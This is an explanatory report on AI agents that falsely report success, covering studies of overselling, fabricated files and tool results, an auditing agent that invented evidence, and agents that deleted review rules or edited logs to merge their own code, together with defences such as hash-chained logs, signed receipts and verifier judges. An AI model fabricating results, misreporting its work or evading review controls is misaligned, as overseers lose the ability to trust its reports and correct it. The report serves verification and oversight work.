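The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each question and saved these as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a sidebar link as verified although it couldn't log in to see the page.

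These rates probably underestimate false reporting in general. The judge counted a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, and omissions were hard to find because the judge had to search the whole session for something missing. The monitor-evasion figure depends heavily on one developer, whose sessions made up almost half of the severe cases. Many other sessions had no review process to evade.

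Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' complaints instead. They collected 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and had a model extract each episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.6% involved an inaccurate report, such as a claim that a test or upload had succeeded when it hadn't.

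This is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions had such a complaint. The true rate of false reports could be higher, because a developer who believes a false report doesn't complain about it. The category also includes honest mistakes.

Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, although complaints of all kinds became less frequent. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in that share when they looked at code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Part of the overall rise may therefore reflect the spread of command-line agents, for which the share was higher (26.7%, against 20.4% for code-editor agents).

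The person who recorded the agent that logged itself out also ran a small test of browser agents. In *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what …*, two models attempted four web tasks 20 times each, and a program checked the page afterwards. The agents falsely reported success in 91 of the 160 runs and never honestly reported a failure. But when the tester deliberately ended the login session halfway through a task, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. In that case the login page had reappeared, which is hard to miss. This suggests that many of the 91 false reports were mistakes or unchecked certainty rather than concealment, though nobody else has repeated the test.

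### Agents that make up the missing file

Sometimes the agent sees the error. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks deliberately made impossible to complete as instructed. In the most striking group, the user asks the agent to download a document that doesn't exist, save it under a given name and analyse it.

An agent counted as honest if it reported that it couldn't find the document, or if it wrote a substitute and included some hint in the file or the final message that the content was synthetic. Even by this generous standard, agents secretly fabricated the file in about 45% of these tasks.

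| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Failure not reported | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Problem not reported | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Undisclosed use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
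| There is no download tool | Undisclosed fake file | 22.3% | 5.0% (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The document doesn't exist | Undisclosed fake file | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5) | 70.0% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but it labelled the file as synthetic. However, when there was no download tool, GPT-5 didn't report the failed download in 72.5% of tasks.

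Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. Their formal definition is

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trajectory, goal)

where Φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In other words, the report looks like a success and the run was a failure. An honest misreading of the screen also satisfies this formula, so it doesn't establish deception by itself. The logs are more telling. In one run, the agent searched for a drug dose, recorded that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose anyway.

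The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because every task had an obstacle and the newest models date from 2025. The judge that classified the answers was also a model. But missing files and broken tools are common, and the users in these tasks did nothing to encourage dishonesty.

Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a particular format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A test report that offers only "passed" and "failed" could have the same effect as a required format, so it should also offer "not tested".

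Telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problems cut the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. In the version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Guo and colleagues also gave an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures with the broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25.0%, and fabrication of nonexistent documents fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. Both measures are easy to add and worth using, but the agent with the reporting tool still fabricated more than a quarter of the missing documents, so agents also need an outside check.

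### Newer models

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. In its May 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any of its earlier models to fail to report flawed code. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

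That is a large improvement if the second-hand figures are right. However, the 65.2% rate suggests that the test was designed to tempt the model into dishonesty, so 4.6%, which comes from the developer's own testing, isn't an estimate for normal use either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company has since added impossible tasks to its tests, but they still have limits. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company released Fable 5.2 in November, so the June models are no longer its newest.

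### An audit that never ran

A second agent assigned to check the first for false reports can invent its evidence too. *Verification Theater in AI Agent Work* (SAMI_SERRAG, 2026) describes such a case from June 2026. It is one developer's account of their own system, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The auditing agent reported that it had read the fully rendered page, found no console messages and seen "exactly 1 request" on the network. But every browser command it issued in that turn had failed because each referred to a tab that was no longer valid, so the agent had never seen the page. It also invented measurements of damage to a file that was intact. The developer counted three fabrications by the auditing agent, while the agent that had built the software reported honestly throughout.

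No model caught any of the three, although the system already paired models from different companies. A script blocked the agent from uploading its changes because the required test evidence didn't exist. Repeating the measurements exposed false figures in about a minute, and a person opened the page in a browser.

The auditor's report was convincing partly because it was specific. (The next section covers how such wording affects a judge model.) According to tianpan.co's *The verification step your agent pretended to perform* (2026), a plain text log can show the same word, "verified", for a check that a tool performed and a check that the model only described. A useful log therefore marks which lines came from the model and which came from the software around it.

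### Showboat: real output in an editable file

Showboat is a small command-line program that copies real output into a document, so the agent doesn't have to describe it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built*, released it in February 2026. An agent uses these commands to build a demonstration one piece at a time:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
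| init | Creates a document with a title and the time |
| note | Adds the agent's commentary |
| exec | Runs a command and records both the command and its output |
| image | Runs a command that produces a picture and adds the picture |
| pop | Removes the most recent piece |
| verify | Runs the document again and checks whether anything changed |
| extract | Reconstructs the Showboat commands that built the document |

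Rodney, which Willison released at the same time, lets the agent control a browser with similar commands for opening a page, clicking a button, running a script and taking a screenshot. With both tools, an agent could document the login repair by recording the click on "Log in", the address the browser then returned, and a screenshot of the dashboard.

Because the Showboat document is an ordinary text file, agents can edit it directly, and Willison has seen them do so. These edits can add "output" that no command produced, which a reader can't distinguish from real output.

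An agent can also mislead the reader without editing the file directly. If a test fails, the agent can use pop to remove the result and try again. It can also run a command that only prints "12 tests passed", and Showboat will correctly record that output. A careful reader might notice that the command ran no tests, but wouldn't see the attempt that was removed. Showboat makes accurate reporting easier, but a record that the agent can rewrite is only slightly better evidence than the agent's own summary.

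### Moving the record out of reach

It is better for the software that runs the agent to record each command and result, and to store the record under an account the agent can't use. If the recorder runs under the same account as an agent with a terminal, the agent can usually edit or delete the record.

Telling the agent to leave the log alone isn't enough. In the forum study, some agents wrote entries in logs that only independent agents were allowed to edit. Another agent, blocked by a script from changing code directly, deleted whatever triggered the script. Another removed the rule that required a review, merged its own code, and then restored the rule. These controls failed because the agents had the access needed to change them.

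A browser recorder captures only what passes through it, so it misses any change the agent makes to the database from a terminal. It also records a "Saved" banner whether or not the save happened. A script that blocks unverified work can also be faulty, so SAMI_SERRAG tests each one with one input it should accept and one it should reject.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones, so the agent can't erase a failed attempt. It can still add a false entry if it has permission to write to the log. An administrator can usually turn off the restriction, so administrator passwords shouldn't be anywhere the agent can read them.

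### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a digest. Each new digest depends on the new entry and the previous digest:

new digest = H(previous digest, new entry)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which gives a digest of 64 characters. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy function that multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the server's status code and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, here 123.

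An agent opens a note, tries to save it and reloads the page. The save fails with a 500 (server error).

| Entry | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the note: 200 | 7 × 123 + 200 = 1,061 | 061 |
| 2. Save the note: 500 | 7 × 61 + 500 = 927 | 927 |
| 3. Reload the page: 200 | 7 × 927 + 200 = 6,689 | 689 |

The recorder sends the last digest, 689, to the reviewer. Later, the agent gets access to the log and changes the 500 to a 200, so that the save appears to have worked.

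If the agent changes nothing else, the reviewer can recalculate the second digest and get 7 × 61 + 200 = 627. The log still has 927, so the reviewer knows something is wrong at entry 2.

A more careful agent would also replace the digests. The second would become 627, and the third would become 589, because 7 × 627 + 200 = 4,589. The log would then be internally consistent, but its last digest would be 589, while the reviewer has 689.

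Without the reviewer's copy, the agent could rebuild the entire chain in an instant and nobody would know. The copy also reveals whether the agent has deleted entries from the end of the chain. If the agent removes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 927, which doesn't match the copy. Entries made after the recorder last sent a digest aren't protected, so the recorder should send digests often.

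The toy function is easy to defeat. If the agent also changes the reload's status code to 300, the last digest is 689 again, because 7 × 627 + 300 = 4,689. No one knows a practical way to find a matching substitute like this for SHA-256.

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the agent writes the log itself and enters 200 for the failed save, the chain will preserve the false entry just as well as a true one.

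### Signed receipts from the service

The service the agent used can also supply evidence. wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 78 agents had to find and use a data-formatting service on a company's website. Each successful response included a code that the server calculated from the response data, the time and a secret key. The agents couldn't produce a valid code themselves because they didn't have the key.

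The author of the experiment made three checks on each claimed success:

1. The code had to match the data and the time. This would expose an invented or altered response.
2. The time had to fall within that round of the experiment, so that an agent couldn't reuse an old receipt.
3. No other agent could have submitted the same receipt.

All 53 successes in the final record passed. The receipts caught less fabrication than the author expected, because most of the agents that failed reported the failure. A receipt also confirmed a success that one agent had logged incorrectly. The agent listed a single request, although the task needed at least two, one to find the service and one to use it.

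These codes are described as signatures, but strictly they are message authentication codes. Anyone who can check one directly must have the secret key, and so could also forge one. To avoid sharing the key, the experiment used a public page where the server does the checking. With a true digital signature, the service signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key.

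Most shops and booking sites don't offer receipts like these. An errand agent can instead point to the order in the user's order history, or to a confirmation email from the shop. The email is better evidence if it goes to a mailbox the agent can't access.

### Genuine receipts for the wrong thing

A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may still not match what the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to cancel order 1142 and the agent cancels order 1124, the shop can issue a genuine signed receipt for the wrong cancellation.

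Coding agents can make the same mistake. An agent might change the checkout code, and the recorder might then sign a log of 12 passing tests that all cover the login page. The valid signature doesn't show that the change was tested, so a reviewer still has to compare the receipt with the claim, including the record number, the action, the code version and the final status.

Receipts also don't help much with claims that something is absent. In one round, wshoffner.dev moved the formatting service to an unusual address, and all eight agents failed to find it. Five reported that the site had no such service, although it was running the whole time. A failed search produces no receipt, so a claim such as "there is no such page" or "there were no errors" needs a record of where the agent looked.

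An agent can also hand over only the receipts from its successful attempts, just as it can submit only its best recording. The service or an independent recorder can prevent this by numbering every attempt, including the failures.

### Running the demonstration again

A reviewer can often repeat a coding agent's demonstration. Showboat's verify command does this, which would normally expose an output that the agent had edited by hand. It won't catch a command that just prints "12 tests passed", because that command prints the same thing every time.

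Rerunning a command can also produce different output even if the agent recorded the original honestly. Willison's sample document fetches a project's description from GitHub, so the output will change whenever someone rewrites the description. Times and random record numbers also change between runs. Willison isn't entirely convinced by the design of the verify command.

The reviewer should run the commands on a fresh copy of the submitted code, on a machine the agent hasn't used. Otherwise the demonstration may work only because of a file or setting the agent left behind. A successful repeat doesn't prove that the agent ran its original test, but the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the software works now.

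With an errand, only the checks that read data are safe to repeat, such as opening the order again to look at its status.

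## Judging a finished run from its record

Few people have time to watch hundreds of recordings, so many developers give the record of a run to a vision-language model (an AI model that reads both text and images) and ask it whether the run succeeded.

The simplest judge makes one request to such a model. The request contains the user's instruction, some screenshots, perhaps the agent's actions and final answer, and the rules for judging. The model replies with its reasons and a verdict, without ever opening the website. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark of 220 browser tasks, gives its judge only screenshots from the original run, because a live page may have changed since then. Anyone can also repeat the judgment later from the same files. (The next section covers verifiers that do inspect the site, such as *VeriCUA*.)

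A judge that sees too little of the record can seem better than it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs at a simulated support desk, which used text instead of a browser. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text it read was the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

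Screenshots also affect a judge's verdicts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two AI judges re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's. The number of successful runs they found among these supposed failures fell from 14 to 8 for the first judge and from 10 to 6 for the second.

### Two earlier judges

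Rosset and colleagues compare their verifier with two earlier designs. One is the judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. In a single request, it receives the agent's final answer and every screenshot, or the last 30 if there are too many, but not the list of actions. In its original test on 300 tasks, it gave the same verdict as people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. But it may accept an answer that the agent made up. In a long run, it also has to find the decisive screenshot among dozens, and it may not receive the early ones.

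The other design is WebJudge, the judge for the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. It lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. (Rosset and colleagues give the limit on screenshots as five in one place and roughly 30 to 50 in another.) WebJudge doesn't see the final answer, so a false answer can't mislead it, but it also can't compare a price the agent reported with the price on the page unless that price appears among the actions. In one comparison, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, while WebVoyager's judge agreed with them 78.7% of the time.

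WebJudge ranks all the screenshots in one list, which can leave a requirement without evidence. If a user wants a hotel and the address of the nearest coffee shop, screenshots of hotel pages may rank high enough to push out the only one that shows the coffee shop's address.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues released their Universal Verifier in April 2026. It splits the judgment of a run into many small requests. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

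A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For the face wash task, the criteria are identifying the recommended product, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission. In an early version, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in the same request, and it tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done.

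Models also add requirements the user never mentioned. In one task, the user asked for a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket details and links, so a good run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the extra requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their improvement in kappa.

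The criteria should also not punish the same mistake twice. In another task, the agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The final answer was still wrong, so the outcome was a failure.

The verifier first scores the run against the rubric using only the agent's text and actions, without images. It keeps this score to compare with a later one.

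**Choosing screenshots.** A model rates every screenshot from 0 to 10 against every criterion. In the face wash run, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for the purchase. The verifier takes the top few screenshots for each criterion separately, so screenshots for one criterion don't displace those for another. If two screenshots tie, it takes the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.

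**Extracting the evidence.** A model writes down what each chosen screenshot shows about the criterion. The verifier uses these notes to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct any wrong assumptions in the rubric.

**Scoring with images.** The verifier scores the run against the rubric again using the visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the agent made something up. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had opened showed 2.8%.

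Claims that something doesn't exist need more care. The verifier accepts "no online booking available" if the agent looked at all the relevant pages and found no booking form. But it rejects an answer about the best hockey team in a conference if the agent checked only one of the conference's two divisions.

**Looking for side effects.** No rubric can list everything an agent might do wrong, so a separate request checks for lasting changes the user didn't ask for. One user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. An agent loses some process points for such a change, and the outcome almost always counts as a failure.

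Such mistakes are easy to miss. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long runs, the main judges found harmful side effects less reliably than any other type of failure. A judge may see that the requested result exists and overlook the action that makes the run unacceptable. A separate search for side effects is therefore sensible, but Rosset and colleagues don't report how well theirs works on its own.

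**Deciding the outcome.** The verifier's last judgment is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It accepts small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not invented facts or unrequested purchases. It can run the final steps several times and use the median process score and the majority outcome verdict. It then labels each mistake by type and step.

All this takes many more requests than the earlier judges made. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 requests without voting, though most of them can run at the same time.

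### Calculating the process score

The process score is

(points earned on the criteria that apply) / (points available on the criteria that apply)

Suppose a user wants the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday, or the fastest connecting flight if there are no direct ones. Some exist, but the agent reports a direct flight that isn't the cheapest.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
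|---|---|---|
| Search for the right route and date | 3 | 3 |
| Report the cheapest direct flight | 4 | 2 |
| If there is no direct flight, report the fastest connection | 3 | Does not apply |

The third criterion drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the score is

(3 + 2) / (3 + 4) = 5/7 = 0.71

Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a process success, so this run fails. Including the third criterion with zero points would lower the score to 5/10, or 0.50, and the agent would lose points for a problem that never arose. Including it with full points would raise the score to 8/10, and the run would pass.

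### How well it agrees with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, with human labels for both process and outcome. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 runs, the internal set. At least two outside annotators labelled each of the other 106, the external set. The table compares each judge's verdicts with the human outcome labels, with the internal result first in each cell and the external result second.

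| Judge and model | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 |

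The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. Process was harder to judge, with a kappa of 0.59 on the internal set and 0.43 on the external one. (The external annotators also agreed with each other less often about process than about outcome.)

Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the design, because giving the earlier judges the same newer model helped only modestly. On the internal set, GPT-5.2 made both judges stricter, so they accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones.

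Their other tests support this only partly. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 on the internal set, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge using the same model, but it accepted 36% of the failed runs. The design helps, but achieving the near-zero false positive rate also requires a strong model.

### Reasons to discount the figures

The internal runs were also used to test the verifier during development. The first author refined the design over 32 experiments, comparing each version with human labels, so the verifier may work better on these runs than on new ones.

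The samples are also small. The internal set contains about 59 failed runs, calculated from the published rates. A verifier that accepts 5% of failed runs would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 59 of them, so the true false positive rate could be several times higher than 0.01.

The external set has a more serious problem. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their labels. The table uses these later labels. With the original labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39 instead of about 0.6, and its false negative rate was 0.62. Its false positive rate was still low, at 0.05.

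The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, and 33 of the changes brought them into line with the verifier. Some of the changes were clearly correct. One annotator had accepted a run that was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche meeting several conditions, but the verifier found a cheaper one in the same search results. The original labels therefore weren't fully reliable either. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the annotators didn't see the other two judges' reasoning. This gives the Universal Verifier an unfair advantage in the comparison.

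The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only for the labels annotators gave after seeing its verdict. On those labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53. On the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, the figures were 0.39 and 0.57.

Browserbase, the company that managed these annotators, employs one of the paper's authors and sells an evaluator that uses the Universal Verifier. It said in its announcement that when the verifier reports a success, the agent did succeed, but the external results don't support this. Only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes by the later labels. At the published rates, the verifier would accept about 12 of these successes and about 7 of the 89 failures. More than a third of the runs it accepted would therefore be failures, even though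 its false positive rate is only 0.08.

### Successes that the judge rejects

The Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of the successful runs in the table. A developer choosing training examples for an agent may accept this, because losing a good example usually does less harm than training on a failed run. But when an agent is running an errand, wrongly rejecting a completed purchase can lead to a second one.

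A judge may reject a successful run because it lacks evidence the agent had. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined the runs that the judge for Microsoft's Fara agent had marked as failures. In about 42% of the wrongly rejected successes, the decisive evidence appeared only in the page's structure, which the agent had read but the judge hadn't seen. In about 21%, the judge reasoned badly, for example by inventing a requirement. In the rest, it overlooked screenshots that proved the success. The researchers' own agent reads the page's structure, so they had a reason to prefer a judge that reads it too. Still, saving the page text with each screenshot is an easy remedy for the missing evidence.

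Choosing a different model also changes the balance between false negatives and false positives. When GPT-5.1 scored the same rubrics on the internal runs, the Universal Verifier's false negative rate was 0.14 and its false positive rate was 0.12. With GPT-5.2, the rates were 0.28 and zero.

Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the verifier. Its most useful change was to give the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the verifier had to name a specific, critical problem before it could reject the run. In a repeat test with identical prompts, the verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, which suggested that part of the gain was luck. A single run is therefore a poor way to compare two small changes to the verifier.

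### Judging from images first

The Universal Verifier gives more weight to screenshots than to the agent's words, and other verifiers do the same. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four AI agents. The first picks milestones, which are the steps needed to complete the task. In a task to take a photo, these might be opening the camera and capturing the picture. The second compares the screenshots from just before and after each milestone to decide whether it happened.

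The third agent looks for gaps, such as a missing check that the result was saved or a milestone supported only by a description of the action. It sends these problems back to the first two agents. The fourth reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

Li and colleagues tested this method on 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and websites, about half of them successful. On average across the models they tried, it was 7.7 percentage points more accurate than a judge that is given only the last two screenshots, and 18.8 points more accurate than a judge that checks the screenshots one at a time and stops as soon as one appears to show success.

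Checking one screenshot at a time gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If it mistakes an unfinished screen for a finished one 3% of the time, and each mistake is independent, it has a 60% chance of wrongly accepting a failed run with 30 screenshots (1 − 0.97³⁰).

The average gains may make OS-Themis look better than it is. One of the models, GPT-5 mini, recognised only 2.9% of the successes when judging from the last two screenshots, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The answers treated as correct also came from the benchmarks' scoring rules, which sometimes reject successful runs.

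### Judging from logs first

An agent with access to a terminal may do most of its work without leaving a useful screenshot. Hu and colleagues therefore built a judge that reads the log first and relies mainly on the agent's messages, actions, and tool output. It uses screenshots only for visual details or where the log is unclear.

The judge considers one criterion at a time. If the task says to look up a value in an application and the agent gets it with a command instead, the criterion can still pass, as long as the log shows the result. The judge doesn't count a claim that appears only in the agent's final message, or a correct result that the agent later overwrote.

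Hu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 80 tasks. People passed 20 of the tasks, and the judge passed 15 of those 20 and no others, for a kappa of 0.818. This is a good result, but the runs came from two open models, one of which couldn't use a terminal. The test didn't include GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and logs matter most for agents like these.

Hu and colleagues report that GPT 5.5's score on one benchmark rose from 45.1% to 85.0% when the judge read everything together, which they offer as evidence that screenshots are not enough. The comparison doesn't show how much the log helped, because the two scores use different measures. The 85.0% counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while the 45.1% comes from the benchmark's official results. If the 45.1% refers to single attempts, three independent attempts would give 1 − 0.549³, or 83.5%, with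 the same judge. Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the extra attempts probably account for a smaller rise.

### Judging from a video

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ExeVRM, a model trained to judge a run from the user's instruction and a video. It doesn't use logs or written reasoning, so it can judge any agent that leaves screenshots, whatever format the agent uses for its actions.

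The "video" is a slideshow with one screenshot for each step. To fit a long run into the model, the software discards most of what doesn't change. It divides each screenshot into small patches and removes large uniform areas, such as an empty background. It then compares each patch with the last one it kept in that position, and keeps the new one only if it differs enough. A very small change, such as one digit in a price, could fall below the threshold, as with the screenshot comparisons described earlier.

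Training a judge requires failed runs as well as successful ones, but two of the three data sources contained mainly successes. Song and colleagues created failures by pairing a successful run with a plausible instruction that it didn't carry out. A recording of someone turning on dark mode, for example, might be paired with an instruction to change the font size. They also used real failures from a desktop benchmark.

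ExeVRM has only 8 billion parameters, but it judged 84.7% of the runs in the paper's test set correctly and recognised 87.7% of the successful ones. GPT-5.2 scored 75.0% and 66.5%. The comparison probably favours ExeVRM, because it was trained for this kind of data. The tests covered desktop systems and Android phones, so its accuracy may differ on browser tasks.

### Which evidence to use

| Main evidence | Suits | Likely to miss |
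|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Errands on ordinary websites; checks of a page's appearance | Work in a terminal; text that appears only in the page's structure |
| Logs | Agents that use commands or tools with clear output | Visual faults; a page that didn't respond to a click |
| One screenshot per step, as a video | Scoring large numbers of runs by different agents | A wrong answer in the final message; anything that appears only between steps |

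Most runs need a mixture of these.

According to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent's written reasoning can also sway a judge that reads it. The judge should therefore give observations, such as screenshots, page text and server replies, more weight than anything the agent says about them. The judge can still use the agent's explanation to decide where to look. If the agent says it found the refund in the order history, the judge should look for a screenshot of that page and reject the claim if the screenshot shows no refund.

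When the user asked a question, the judge needs to read the agent's answer and compare it with the pages the agent saw, so the answer has to stay in the record even if the rest of the agent's writing is removed.

Ranking the evidence this way doesn't help when the page itself shows a false "Saved" banner. If the record contains no readback, the judge should be able to answer "not enough evidence" instead of having to choose between success and failure.

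## Checking the final state with code or with a second agent

When a judge can't tell from the record whether the data was stored, the developer has to check the application itself. They can write a program that queries the data after the run, or give a second agent access to the application and ask it to look for the data.

### Comparing the data before and after

As in BreakingWeb, a program can check the errand of marking five invoice emails as read by comparing the mailbox's records before and after the run. The required changes are the five invoices going from unread to read, and any other change is forbidden. The run passes only if

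set of changed records = set of required records

Simpler checks give wrong answers in some cases:

| What the agent marked as read | Check the five invoices only | Count the changed messages only | Compare the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five invoices | passes | passes | passes |
| Four invoices | fails | fails | fails |
| All five invoices and a newsletter | passes | fails | fails |
| Four invoices and a newsletter | fails | passes | fails |

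In practice, a check that forbids "any other change" needs exceptions. A new message may arrive during the run, or the mail server may update a "last opened" time, and the check would then fail a good run. But each exception can also cause the check to miss real damage.

Many applications don't keep everything in one database. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write checking programs for 33 desktop applications. Depending on the application, these programs read its state through a browser's debugging connection, an office suite's scripting interface, a settings database or the saved file. A typical task has about seven checks. Before running them, the software tries to save any open work in applications where saving matters, which could turn a failure into a pass if the agent being tested forgot to save.

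Forbidden changes are hard to list in advance. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop and web tasks, includes separate checks for harmful side effects in some tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, and published a secret access key with it. A check that only looked for the project on GitLab would have passed this run. In another run, the agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space was free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

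### Checks that are too strict or too loose

A coded check can reject a correct solution because the check's author expected a different one. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, re-examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, the older and shorter version of the same benchmark. Two researchers agreed that the benchmark's scripts had wrongly rejected 34 runs, about 14% of the successful ones, and found none that the scripts had wrongly accepted.

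In one rejected run, the agent had to rename a photo of Mount Hua after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another, the user asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C.

Checks can also be too loose. Scale, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, looked for both kinds of fault in 38 of its own office tasks and in tasks from OSWorld 2.0. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, describe these:

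| Fault in the check | Result |
|---|---|
| It demands one exact format or time | An agent that schedules a meeting slightly off the expected time scores zero, like an agent that did nothing |
| It looks for the right numbers anywhere in the file | A heap of unlabelled figures gets full marks |
| It looks for words from the instruction | An agent scores well by copying the instruction into the document |
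| It checks little beyond whether a file exists | A blank template or an unedited file scores over 80% |
| Its reference answer is wrong | Correct work fails |
| It scores the same figure in several files | One right answer earns points in the spreadsheet, the report and the slides |

They don't report how common each fault is, but one of their tests measured how often checking programs pass a document with a serious error. Coding models had written 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 programs failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

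Averaging explains the small deductions. If a financial memo has 20 equally weighted checks and only the headline figure is wrong, it scores 19/20, or 0.95. Scale's remedy is to make the essential facts a condition for getting any points in the final verdict:

final score = gate × (points earned / points available)

The gate is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise, so the memo now scores 0. A developer training an agent can still use the points without the gate to see partial progress.

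The rate comes from a company's blog post about checks it generated itself, so it may differ elsewhere. A developer can easily run the same test before relying on the invoice check. They can mark only four of the five invoices by hand and confirm that the check fails, then mark all five and a newsletter and confirm that it fails again.

### Coded checks against a model judge

Despite these faults, coded checks can be more accurate than a model judge. Wei and colleagues had people label finished runs of 120 tasks, then scored the same runs with their code and with a model judge that read the action log and selected screenshots. The code agreed with the human labels on 113 tasks, while the model judge agreed with them on 95.

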